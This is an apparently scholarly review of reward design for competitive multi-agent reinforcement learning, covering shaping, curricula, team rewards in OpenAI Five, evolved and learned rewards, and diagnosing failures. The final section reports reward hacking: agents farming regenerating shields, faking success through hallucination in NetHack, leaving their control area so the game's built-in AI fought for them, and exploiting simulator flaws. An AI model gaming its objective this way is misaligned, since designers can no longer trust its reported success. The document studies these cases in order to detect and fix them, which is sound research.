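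A permanent bonus for staying upright can make a draw more rewarding than a win in sumo, even though the rules gave both wrestlers −1,000 for a draw. Suppose, for illustration, that the bonus is 6 per step and a bout lasts at most 500 steps. An agent that wins at step 100 earns 600 from the bonus and 1,000 for the win, a total of 1,600. An agent that stands still until the bout is drawn earns 3,000 from the bonus and loses 1,000 for the draw, a total of 2,000. Once the bonus has faded to zero, the win is worth 1,000 and the draw −1,000.

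The shootout kept some bonuses for good form as part of the reward for the result. A successful defender received an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found that this made its defending look more realistic. A save that earned both bonuses received twice the reward of one that earned neither.

Phasing out a temporary reward protects the objective in a different way than potential-based shaping does. By the end, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the final objective is correct whatever the temporary reward was. But the temporary reward determines the policy the agent starts the competitive phase with, and later training may not undo bad habits. The designer also has to choose when to start and finish reducing the temporary reward. If it disappears before the agents can win occasionally, the original problem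 returns.

A designer can combine the two methods by using a potential that fades to zero. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change over time without altering the equilibria, provided the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), which evaluates the potential at the time of each state. The equilibria therefore stay the same even before the potential reaches zero.

Ritz and colleagues tried the reverse: their factory agents first learned to process items, and penalties for collisions and for using the wrong machines were added later in training. With eight agents that learned independently, this reduced violations almost as much as applying every penalty from the start, and the agents finished their work sooner. With another algorithm, which learns a shared value for the whole group, adding the penalties later disrupted training and brought little gain in speed.

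In a further test, six agents had to freeze during an emergency signal. When every penalty applied from the start of training, they obeyed but failed to finish their tasks within the 50-step limit. When the penalties started halfway through training, the agents learned to do both. The result could differ in an adversarial game, because the opponents would also adapt to the change, but it supports teaching an agent to compete before penalising its fouls heavily.

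### Permanent rewards in fighting games

Many designers keep a dense reward throughout training, as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agents. FightLadder provides a simple example for Street Fighter and similar games, in which a player who runs out of hit points loses the round. Li and colleagues reward an agent for the damage it inflicts, penalise it for the damage it receives, and add a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing. A user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights of these terms.

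In a simplified version, the agent receives a reward of λ for each hit point its opponent loses and −1 for each one it loses itself. An exchange of blows is then worthwhile if λ times the damage inflicted exceeds the damage received. At λ = 1, the agent gains only if it inflicts more damage than it receives, but at λ = 3, it gains even when it loses twice as many hit points as its opponent.

A high λ also gives the two players a common interest. If both use λ = 3 and each loses 10 hit points, each earns 30 − 10 = 20, so both gain from trading blows. Li and colleagues note that a dense reward can make the game general-sum in this way. With λ = 1 for both players, one side's reward for damage always equals the other's penalty.

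These rewards are closely related to potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, each one is the change in a potential equal to λ times the hit points the opponent has lost, minus the hit points the agent has lost. Potential-based shaping would deduct the accumulated total when the round ends, but here the agent keeps it. The damage reward is therefore in effect a bonus for the margin of victory, with the same risk as training a Go program on its score. Deducting the total would restore the theorem's guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged, but λ would then have no lasting effect on how aggressively the agent should play.

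Li and colleagues intended the dense reward to agree with the win rate, so that the player who wins more often also earns more on average. Whether it does depends on the size of the win bonus. Suppose each player starts with 100 hit points, λ = 1, and one player wins 60% of rounds by a single point but loses the rest by 100. Its average margin is 0.6 − 40 = −39.4. If the win bonus and loss penalty are equal in size, they add an average of 0.2 times the bonus. This player therefore earns more than its opponent only if the bonus exceeds 197, about twice its starting hit points.

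### Starting closer to the goal: Generals.io

The third remedy changes the starting positions instead of the reward. In Generals.io, the players' bases normally lie at least 17 steps apart, and fog hides everything except a player's own territory and the cells next to it. Straka, Lisý and Schmid found that training directly on this game was ineffective because an untrained agent rarely finds the enemy base by chance, so they placed the bases close together at first and moved them apart in five stages.

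| Stage | Steps between the bases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 | 17–28 |

The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that made random moves. The fixed opponent was necessary because an agent that plays against itself wins about half its games, however good it is. The distance ranges of neighbouring stages overlapped, so the agent never faced an entirely unfamiliar task. The last stage was the real game.

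This method rewards only winning, but it does not ensure that the agent improves quickly at first. In a separate test of the training method, with the same win/loss reward, Straka and colleagues trained five copies of the agent on the most informative quarter of their data. Two stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours of a 24-hour run, while the other three finished ahead of every other run in the test.

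Close starts also suit Generals.io because they favour neither player. In the pursuit game, a pursuer that starts very close to the evader would win almost every episode, and the evader would learn little because all its actions lead to the same loss. A designer would have to mix starts that favour the pursuer with starts that favour the evader. Training only from easy starts can also leave an agent without experience of other positions. This may be one reason Lockheed Martin's close-range "shooter" policy did worse from neutral starts than the control-zone policy.

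The final agent, trained with the curriculum and a reward of +1 or −1, reached superhuman play. During two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Did shaping help in Generals.io?

A year earlier, an agent for the same game had seemed to need shaping. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a network to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play. Without shaping, the agent soon focused on gathering an army and attacking, a strategy that experienced opponents could fend off. Straka and Schmid then added a potential based on the ratios between the two players' land, armies and castles (captured sites that produce extra troops). The shaped agent built up a material advantage,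 took fewer risks, and won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

The two projects differed in much more than the reward.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random network |
| Reward | Win/loss plus potential-based shaping | Win/loss only |
| Training opponents | Its three latest predecessors | Its current self |
| Distance between bases | As in the real game | Five stages |
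| Reinforcement learning | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |
| Result on the ladder | Top 25 | First |

The second agent's success therefore cannot show that shaping is useless. Straka and colleagues tested shaping directly in eight smaller runs on one GPU each, four with shaping and four without. All eight used the distance curriculum. The potential was the sum of a term for army size and a term for land, each limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, and was zero at the end of the game. A player that reached the maximum lead and then won would receive 0.6 during the game and 0.4 at the end, still for a total of 1.

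They compared the runs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of games.

| Training iterations | Time | Average lead of the shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,500 | About 7 hours | Behind |
| 5,000 | 24 hours | 149 Elo |
| 10,000 | 48 hours | 93 Elo |

Shaping thus did not help at the very start of training, when it might seem most useful. The curriculum may have already made it unnecessary at that stage. When the bases are a few steps apart, an immediate attack wins, and holding more land than the opponent makes no difference.

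The later averages combine very different results. After 48 hours, two of the four pairs were nearly level, at +2 and −1 Elo, while in the other two the shaped run led by 152 and 219 Elo. With only four pairs, the size of the remaining advantage is very uncertain.

The results of 2025 and 2026 are compatible if shaping mainly saves training time. A win rate of 71.9% corresponds to about 163 Elo, close to the lead in the newer experiment after 24 hours. The 2025 agent also trained on fewer steps. Its simulator ran at about 3,500 steps per second on a 12-core processor, which would give roughly 0.45 billion steps in 36 hours. The small runs of 2026 had played 1.3 billion steps after 24 hours, and the final agent played about 40 billion. In self-play, reckless attacks stop working once the opponent learns to defend, so an unshaped agent may abandon them if it trains long enough.

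The 71.9% may also overstate the general benefit, because it measures success against one opponent with a particular weakness. Against the agent that only imitated humans, shaping raised the win rate from 68.8% to 73.6%, a gain of about 41 Elo. The comparison also involved only one agent of each kind, and the newer experiment shows how much the benefit can vary between runs.

The earlier shaping may also have changed the objective. Straka and Schmid do not specify the potential at the end of a game. It could reach 1, so if it was not set to zero at the end, a player that lost its base while far ahead in material would have received −1 + 1 = 0. That would reward caution directly, so the agent's safer style would not come only from faster learning.

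Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage of shaping shrinks further with more training, but nobody has trained an agent with shaping at the scale of the final agent. The small runs also do not show whether shaping could replace the curriculum, because all of them used both or the curriculum alone. For a project with one GPU and a day or two, a shaping potential that is zero at the end of the game looks worth adding. With much more compute, the win/loss reward and a curriculum have been enough in this game, and the designer does not have to guess which positions are good.

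## Rewarding teams and tuning the weights

When a side has several agents, the designer also has to decide how to divide each reward among them. The division determines whether an agent has a reason to help its teammates and how easily it can learn which of its own actions mattered. Team games also tend to reward many events, and the designer has to set a weight for each.

### Shared, individual and difference rewards

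Suppose two pursuers, A and B, chase one evader, and the team gets a reward of 1 for each capture (the numbers in this example are invented). If A blocks the evader's escape route while B goes for the capture, they succeed in 90% of episodes. If both go for the capture, they get in each other's way and succeed in only 50%, with each making half of the captures.

With individual rewards, only the pursuer that makes the capture receives the reward of 1. Pursuer A then earns nothing by blocking and an average of 0.25 by racing B to the evader, so it races, and the team's success rate falls to 50%.

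A shared reward gives 1 to both pursuers for any capture. Blocking now earns A 0.9 on average and racing earns it 0.5, so A has the right incentive. But the shared reward is a noisy signal of A's own contribution. If B captures the evader alone while A circles in a corner, A still receives the full reward, and the learning algorithm reinforces circling. A needs many episodes to average out the effects of its teammate's luck and skill, and it needs even more with additional teammates.

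A difference reward keeps the incentive and removes much of the noise. If G is the team's reward, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned without agent i, or with agent i following some fixed default behaviour. Suppose B on its own would capture the evader 40% of the time. Blocking then earns A an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and racing earns it 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The gap of 0.4 is exactly what the team gains when A blocks. Nothing A does can change G₋ᵢ, so whatever raises A's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. And when A circles in a corner while B makes the capture, A receives 1 − 1 = 0.

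G₋ᵢ is hard to find because nobody observes the episode that would have happened without A. The designer has to simulate or estimate that episode, and in an adversarial game this must include the opponent's reaction to A's absence. Suppose A guards the only gap in a wall, so the evader never tries to get through, and B captures it. If the designer removes A but replays the evader's recorded path, B makes the same capture and A's difference reward is 0, which gives A no reason to keep guarding the gap. An evader that could react would have escaped through the gap, so A's true contribution is 1.

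### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a cruder method for its Dota 2 agents, mixing individual and shared rewards in proportions that changed during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions by two games to none in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A copy of the same neural network controlled each hero.

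A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward given only for winning arrives very late. The developers also rewarded events that human players generally consider good and penalized those they consider bad. They drew up the list once, from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. The table shows part of the list.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
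|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn their own rewards, and the developers wanted to reduce the total. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after it spends or loses the gold.

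The developers then adjusted these rewards in three ways. They subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. Without this step, both teams could do well by collecting gold without fighting. If all ten heroes gain 500 gold, each earns 3 before the subtraction and 0 after it. The subtraction also spreads some rewards across a team. When a hero dies, its team's average falls by 0.2, so each of its five enemies gains 0.2, no matter which of them made the kill.

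The next adjustment corrects for time. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events would produce most of the reward and learning would neglect the opening. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes played. The factor is about 0.10 after 45 minutes. This also raises the relative value of winning as the game goes on. A barracks nominally earns more than a win, but after 30 minutes it earns only 1.3, while a win still earns 5.

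The last adjustment, team spirit, deals with the credit problem. If hero i has earned ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ, the team spirit, runs from 0 (every hero for itself) to 1 (equal shares). As an invented example, hero A dies in a fight, at a cost of 1, which allows hero B to collect gold worth 2. The other three heroes earn nothing, so the team's average is 0.2.

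| Team spirit τ | A, who dies | B, who collects the gold | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 | 1.46 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The five rewards add up to 1 in every row. The sacrifice benefits the team, but A gains from it only if τ is above five sixths, so modest sharing would not encourage it.

Team spirit also changes how much a win counts relative to a hero's own death. All five heroes receive the reward for a win, so it stays at 5 for any τ. A hero's own death lowers its reward by 1 at τ = 0 but by only 0.2 at τ = 1. Before the time adjustment, a win therefore offsets five of the hero's own deaths at τ = 0 and 25 at τ = 1.

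Berner and colleagues wanted to end with τ = 1 because the team's success was the real objective. They started lower because a hero that is still learning to fight gets clearer feedback from its own results. They similarly lengthened the agents' planning horizon, raising the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run. This increased the time it took a reward to lose half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes.

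### Testing OpenAI Five's rewards

In small experiments that varied one part of the design at a time, Berner and colleagues found that a team spirit (τ) of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. This supports starting with a low τ and increasing it. The experiment covered only early training, so their claim that τ = 1 is best later remains a hypothesis.

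Another run removed the intermediate rewards. The agents still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised the developers, but they needed far more experience to do so. They seemed weaker in the opening, but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, when the result follows soon after their actions. The run was too small to show whether agents could reach championship level without intermediate rewards.

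The developers penalized heroes for straying from their assigned parts of the map because all five tended to move as a group along one path, which brought quick rewards but left resources elsewhere uncollected. A later comparison with and without these assignments showed little benefit from them.

Zero-sum shaping prevents the two teams from earning reward together, but it does not guarantee that more reward means more wins. A gap between shaped reward and winning was discovered by accident when a developer, while debugging, replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered version won about 55% of games against the original. Both versions earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

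Team spirit may also have affected which items the agents could learn to use. When the developers repeated the training from scratch, a powerful item called Divine Rapier made the agents worse. A hero who dies drops the item, and anyone can pick it up, so it may make rewards less predictable. In the original run, the item had become available only after τ reached 1, and the developers suspect that this prevented the problem. They did not test that explanation separately.

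### Balancing unequal sides: FortAttack

Both Dota 2 teams have the same goal, but when the sides have different goals, one may win so often that neither learns much. This happened in FortAttack, a simulated game between five guards and five attackers, designed for *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020). Every agent can fire a laser that kills opponents in its beam. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill every attacker or hold out until the time limit.

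An agent that fires and misses receives a small penalty. Deka and Sycara found that the attackers always won unless this penalty was larger for them than for the guards. With the larger penalty, the advantage shifted between the teams several times. The guards learned to fire continuously across the front of the fort, and the attackers learned to slip round the sides. When the guards spread out in response, most of the attackers began to approach from the right while one waited on the left for a chance to get in.

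Deka and Sycara describe this last strategy as deception that helps the whole team. Their reward table gives the large reward for reaching the fort only to the attacker that gets there, so the decoys gained nothing from the win. They may have been trying to reach the fort themselves, since every attacker also earns a small reward for moving closer. Similarly, only guards still alive at the end are rewarded for a victory, so a guard has little reason to sacrifice itself.

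A reward penalty can discourage attackers from firing freely, but they can still do it unless the rules change. Suppose attackers that fire freely win 90% of episodes and miss eight shots per episode, while attackers that fire only when certain win 50% and never miss. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, any penalty above 0.05 per miss gives the cautious strategy a higher average reward. The training results then look even, but the guards have practised against attackers that hold their fire. A new opponent that isn't penalised for misses can still fire freely and win at least 90% of the time. A limit on ammunition would restrict that opponent too.

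A rule change is therefore the better choice when the designer is free to define the game. If the real task favours one side, changing the rules would misrepresent it, but a penalty that fades out can keep both sides learning without altering the final task. Deka and Sycara also justify their penalty as realistic, since real attackers would avoid revealing themselves by shooting. That argument works only if being seen is not already a disadvantage in the game. In FortAttack every agent can always see every other agent, so the penalty has to supply that disadvantage.

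### Evolving the weights

A designer can let the weights evolve instead of setting them by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) did this for agents that learned to play capture the flag in a first-person video game. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, a weighted sum of game events, but was selected according to whether it won. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to simulated football with two players a side.

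Their system trained 32 agents at once in two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Draw four agents at random and split them into two teams.
2. Play a match, which ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.
3. Update each agent's network to increase its own internal reward.

The outer loop changes the internal rewards:

1. Update the agents' ratings from the match results.
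2. Compare an agent with another member of the population. If its expected win rate against that agent is below 47%, replace its network and settings with copies of the other agent's.
3. Randomly alter the copied settings, including the reward weights.
4. Let the agent gather fresh experience and train for a while before it can be replaced or copied again.

The internal reward had four parts: scoring, conceding, running towards the ball, and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. An agent whose weights make it chase the ball pointlessly can earn a lot of internal reward, but it loses matches, so other agents' weights replace its own. Assigning credit is also a problem in the outer loop, because a weak agent can win with a strong teammate. Random pairings average this out over many matches, and Liu and colleagues let each noisy result change the ratings only slightly.

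The weight on running towards the ball fell quickly once the agents had learned to move. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero at first and grew again late in training, so the agents learned to score before learning to defend. Each part of the reward also had its own evolving discount factor, which rose for goals and for moving the ball forward but fell for running towards the ball. The evolved schedule was roughly the same as the one OpenAI's developers had chosen by hand, with a long horizon for winning and a short one for basic skills.

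The reward had no term for passing, but the agents passed more often as training went on. To test this, Liu and colleagues placed a player with the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate on one side. After 5 billion training steps, the agents completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56.

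These results do not show how much of the improvement came from evolving the weights. Liu and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time, and evolution was already in place when they added the shaping rewards, so their comparisons include no run with shaping and fixed weights. With separate discount factors, the agents learned faster but ended up performing worse against a fixed set of opponents than agents trained without them. The method also requires training a population of agents, which takes a lot of compute when a single run lasts weeks.

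A language model can propose the new rewards in the outer loop, as in the Gran Turismo experiment by Ma, Subramanian and colleagues. That search relied on a second model's evaluations instead of match results, so it lacked the protection that comes from selecting rewards by whether agents win.

### Learning a reward from ranked games

A designer who can recognise good play but cannot write down a reward for it may be able to learn one from examples. The usual method takes pairs of recorded games in which one is known to be better, and trains a network to assign rewards that agree with the ranking. If the network gives two games total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the second is better with probability

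exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For totals of 1 and 2, this is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the known rankings as probable as possible.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to maritime capture the flag, a game in which robotic boats try to carry the enemy's flag home without being tagged. A person played 50 games by giving the boats commands such as "attack" and "guard", and a network learned to imitate these choices. The researchers then made the imitator play worse by replacing some of its commands with random ones. They ranked games with less randomness above those with more, so nobody had to judge the games by hand.

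A team that plays more randomly sometimes does better by luck, so SPLASH discards any pair in which the lower-ranked game had a better score or result. It also requires the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at any starting position, and lower at the end of a lost game. An earlier method, D-REX, compared short excerpts and never ranked a later excerpt below an earlier one. It therefore learned that positions improve with time, which is wrong for a team that is losing. In tests, the SPLASH reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, and it followed the true score much more closely than the D-REX reward did.

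This shows that the learned reward can recognise good play, but not that an agent trained on it would play well. A training algorithm would search for behaviour that the reward overvalues, and the recorded games may not contain such behaviour. The imitator, which had never trained on the learned reward, won 99 of 100 simulated games against a scripted opponent. It also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. These three games mainly show that the imitator's tactics work outside the simulator, though Crowley and colleagues take them as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for real tasks.

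ARMS (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains several agents at once on a learned reward, alternating between two phases. The agents first practise with the current learned reward. The system then ranks pieces of their recorded play by the original, infrequent reward and updates the learned reward to match that ranking.

Abboud and Gal support this design with a theorem about equilibria. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent has the same best responses under the original and learned rewards if both rank every possible course of play for that agent in the same order. If the rankings match for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

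The theorem requires the rankings to agree exactly, but training only makes them agree approximately. It also requires a deterministic environment, and its proof assumes that the other agents' behaviour is predictable once their policies are fixed. In many adversarial games, however, good players randomise. A ranking is then not enough, because the best choice depends on how much better one result is than another. For example, two reward functions can both rank a draw between a loss and a win, yet differ in how much risk the best policy takes.

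Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a grid where up to 32 agents had to reach a series of destinations without blocking one another. The original reward gave an agent 0.01 for each step onto a marked path to its destination, and the environment usually delivered the accumulated total every 20 steps. With 16 agents, training with ARMS yielded 78% more of this reward than training without shaping. But the agents together reached only about one destination every two episodes, because they had learned to step back and forth and collect the same reward repeatedly.

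The original reward had the flaw of any progress bonus that does not penalize retreating, and ARMS learned to reproduce that reward's rankings. The two phases then reinforced each other, because the agents produced mostly repetitive play and the learned reward had few examples of anything better. When Abboud and Gal made the agents explore more, 16 agents reached about eight destinations per episode, though results varied widely. They published arrival rates only for ARMS, so the figures do not show whether it was better than the alternatives at reaching destinations. On unfamiliar maps, the 32-agent version had 45% fewer collisions than agents trained without shaping.

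All of these tests involved pathfinding, where agents get in each other's way but none tries to make another fail. Abboud and Gal did not test ARMS against an opponent in combat, which could learn to provoke the situations that the learned reward misjudges.

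## How reward specifications fail in adversarial play

When a trained agent behaves badly, either the reward favours the bad behaviour or the agent has not yet learned anything better. The two cases need different fixes, because more training makes an agent better at exploiting a faulty reward, and a new reward may do little for an agent that has barely begun to learn from a sound one.

A designer can usually tell a faulty reward specification from a training problem by running a policy that plays as intended against the same opponents as the suspect policy. This policy can be a hand-written program, an older saved version or a copy trained on a corrected reward. If it earns less of the original training reward than the suspect policy, the specification is at fault. If it earns more, the problem is in the training, because the agent failed to find the intended play.

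Logs help the designer decide which failure to test for, especially if they record each part of the reward separately for both sides, along with how often each ending occurs.

| Failure | Typical pattern in the logs | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Success condition met by an unintended route | Success rate jumps while other signs of skill stay flat | Judge the same episodes by a second, independent test of success |
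| Shaping collected without a contest | Shaping makes up most of the return; episodes are long, with few hits or captures | Compare the return with that of a policy that fights |
| Both sides profit | The two sides' returns rise together | Add the two returns in each episode |
| Flaw in the simulator or scorer | A sudden gain tied to one place, action or state | Repeat the episodes with the flaw removed, or in another simulator |
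| Passivity | Many timeouts and little contact | Force attacks from saved positions and count how many succeed |
| Reckless attack | Short episodes, many wins and many losses, few draws | Compare attacking with waiting from the same positions |

### A squad that stopped fighting

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) trained a squad of five game characters to fight a single scripted opponent. All five share one policy, which takes a tactic as input: surround, attack, flank or retreat. Each training episode used a randomly chosen tactic, and each tactic had its own shaping reward. In the finished game, a small language model, Mistral 7B, reads a summary of the fight every five seconds and chooses the tactic.

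The table gives the rewards after the repair. The distance to the opponent is d, and 42.43 is the diagonal of the arena.

| Event or tactic | Reward to a squad member |
|---|---|
| Being near the opponent | 0.01 × (1 − d/42.43) per step |
| Staying alive | 0.001 per step |
| Landing a hit | 0.5 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Defeating the opponent | 5 to each survivor |
| Losing the whole squad | −2 to each member |
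| Surround | Up to 0.005 per step, depending on the angle to the opponent |
| Attack | A further 0.01 × (1 − d/42.43) per step |
| Flank | 0.0075 per step while at the opponent's side |
| Retreat | 0.005 × d/42.43 per step, but −0.005 within 8 units of the opponent |

In the first training run, the squad's reward collapsed after about 1.6 million of the planned 3 million steps. The opponent at that stage was scripted to keep away from the squad. When the squad's tactic was also to retreat, it collected shaping rewards without fighting.

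Nair and Karim report that the original retreat reward could fully cancel the reward for being near the opponent. They don't clearly state its original size, but the cancellation is exact if it was twice the repaired value:

0.01 × (1 − d/42.43) + 0.01 × d/42.43 = 0.01.

With those numbers, a squad member would earn the same at every distance beyond 8 units and less at closer distances. Its only reason to approach would be the chance of a hit, and hits were hard to get because the opponent moved faster than the squad. With the halved retreat reward, the sum is 0.01 − 0.005 × d/42.43, which grows as the squad approaches, at least until it is 8 units away.

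A shaping reward can also add up to more than the reward for winning. Suppose an agent receives 0.005 for every step it avoids a fight and 10 for a win. Avoiding the fight for 3,000 steps earns 15, more than a win. This sum ignores discounting, which can reverse the result. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 0.005 is worth only 0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5 at the start. An agent certain to win should then fight if it can win within about 298 steps.

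Nair and Karim used γ = 0.99 and a win bonus of 5, so the undiscounted sum doesn't explain their collapse. Discounting also made the win bonus a weak incentive, because at roughly 50 simulation steps per second, a win ten seconds away was worth less than 1% of its bonus. The squad's behaviour therefore depended mainly on hits and shaping, and the cancelled reward for approaching seems the more likely cause of the collapse.

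If the squad had found a loophole, its reward would have risen as it stopped fighting, but the reward fell. Retreating was therefore probably a poor choice even under the faulty reward. The shaping seems to have damaged learning by filling the training data with episodes that contained no combat. Comparing the squad's returns with those of a squad that fought the same opponent would have settled whether retreating was the worse choice.

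### Repairing the retreat reward

Nair and Karim halved every shaping reward except the one for attack. They also stopped assigning the retreat tactic against the evasive opponent and a third opponent that sometimes retreats. The second run finished without a collapse. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

Removing a tactic from training also leaves the policy unprepared to use it. In testing, the language model sometimes chose retreat against the third opponent, a combination the policy had not practised.

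Potential-based shaping would stop the squad from collecting reward continually by standing far away, but it would also leave the best policy unchanged, and these rewards were meant to produce lasting differences in tactics. Capping the total shaping reward per episode is more suitable here. A cap of 1, for example, can still distinguish the tactics without rivalling a win bonus of 5. Alternatively, the designer could give the shaping reward only for a few seconds after either side lands a hit, so that it depends on a fight taking place.

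The main evaluation metric could not have revealed the failure. Nair and Karim measured how long a fight lasted, up to 120 seconds, and treated longer fights as a sign of a more adaptive squad. Two sides that retreated until time ran out would get the highest possible score. The metric also penalized quick wins. Against the evasive opponent, the squad guided by the language model won 93% of fights, compared with 90% for a squad trained and tested without tactics, but it scored worse because it won faster.

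### Damage that grows back

A shaping reward can keep an agent in a fight it has no reason to finish. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, many first-hand, of AI systems that surprised their developers. It includes them because they were surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, has described a reward that failed in this benchmark. A team of learning agents fights a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, each agent controlling one unit. The agents earned a reward for damaging an enemy's hit points or shield, and some enemies have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to damage the shield, wait for it to recover and damage it again, even when they could have destroyed the enemy.

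In a hypothetical example, an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Destroying it immediately earns a reward of 150, but stripping its shield ten times, letting it regenerate each time, and then destroying the enemy earns 10 × 50 + 150 = 650.

Agents can collect reward repeatedly by damaging a shield that recovers, and the logs would reveal this. Damage to a single enemy should never earn more reward than the enemy's starting hit points and shield points combined, so a total above 150 means that the agents were rewarded for the same points more than once. A designer could fix this by subtracting reward when the shield recovers, so that each cycle of damage and recovery adds up to zero, or by rewarding damage only when it brings the enemy's combined hit points and shield points to a new low.

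### Success by an unintended route

A success condition fails when the program tests for a sign of success that can also appear when the task hasn't been completed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play NetHack, a game about exploring a monster-filled dungeon. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more often than the researchers had expected.

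Recordings showed that the agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made every nearby creature appear as a randomly changing character. Eventually one creature looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program, which checked only the displayed symbol, recorded a success.

The dungeon level would have been a good independent check here, because an agent cannot meet the real Oracle on the first level. The fix is to check the creature's true identity in the game's internal state. In a pursuit game, a similar check might confirm that no wall separates the players at the moment of capture.

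If possible, the designer should write the second test before looking at the agent's successes. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to write a test that excludes only the exploit already found. Sony AI's successive rules for assigning blame in collisions had this weakness.

### Flaws in the simulator or the scorer

Even when the reward is sound, an agent can obtain it through a fault in the surrounding program. Early agents in the StarCraft challenge, trained without shaping, did this by running out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program, which plays fairly well, then took over the units and fought the battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers discovered the fault when they watched the games.

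The reward curve could not show this, because the wins were real. The share of time steps in which the agents controlled their own units would have shown it. To confirm the cause, a designer can disable the takeover and replay the same policy. If the win rate falls sharply, the built-in program was responsible for the wins.

The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer intervened. They therefore did not have to choose a penalty for leaving that would outweigh an easy win.

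A simulator's errors are harder to find and remove if it is a neural network. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, which was possible only because of an error in the imitation. Such policies fail in the real game, so the most convincing check is to test them there or in a second simulator built separately. This can also catch ordinary programming errors, such as the physics engine faults that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited.

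### When both sides profit

Two learning opponents can settle into behaviour that benefits both if their rewards are not zero-sum. In an invented example, a pursuer receives 0.01 for every step it spends within 2 metres of an evader, and the evader receives 0.01 for every step it survives. A capture gives the pursuer +1 and the evader −1. If the pursuer follows at 1.9 metres for 1,000 steps, each side earns 10, so neither has a reason to end the chase, ignoring discounting.

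Both learning curves rise in this situation, which is easily mistaken for progress by both players. In a zero-sum game, the two returns add up to zero in every episode, but here they add up to 20. Some general-sum games are meant to produce a surplus, so a positive total does not prove that something is wrong. The designer has to find out which reward terms produce the surplus and whether the players earn it by competing.

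One repair is to subtract the opponent's reward from each player's, the two-player version of what OpenAI did in Dota 2. The pursuer then earns 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 per step for following closely and 1 − (−1) = 2 for a capture, so it should finish the chase. The subtraction removes the players' common interest, though it does not make the shaping correct.

Collusion can also involve only some of the learners. Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED method trains an agent on tasks designed by an adversary. To keep the adversary from setting impossible tasks, they added a partner that attempts them too. The adversary and its partner both earn the partner's score minus the agent's, so the adversary should look for tasks that the partner can do but the agent cannot yet.

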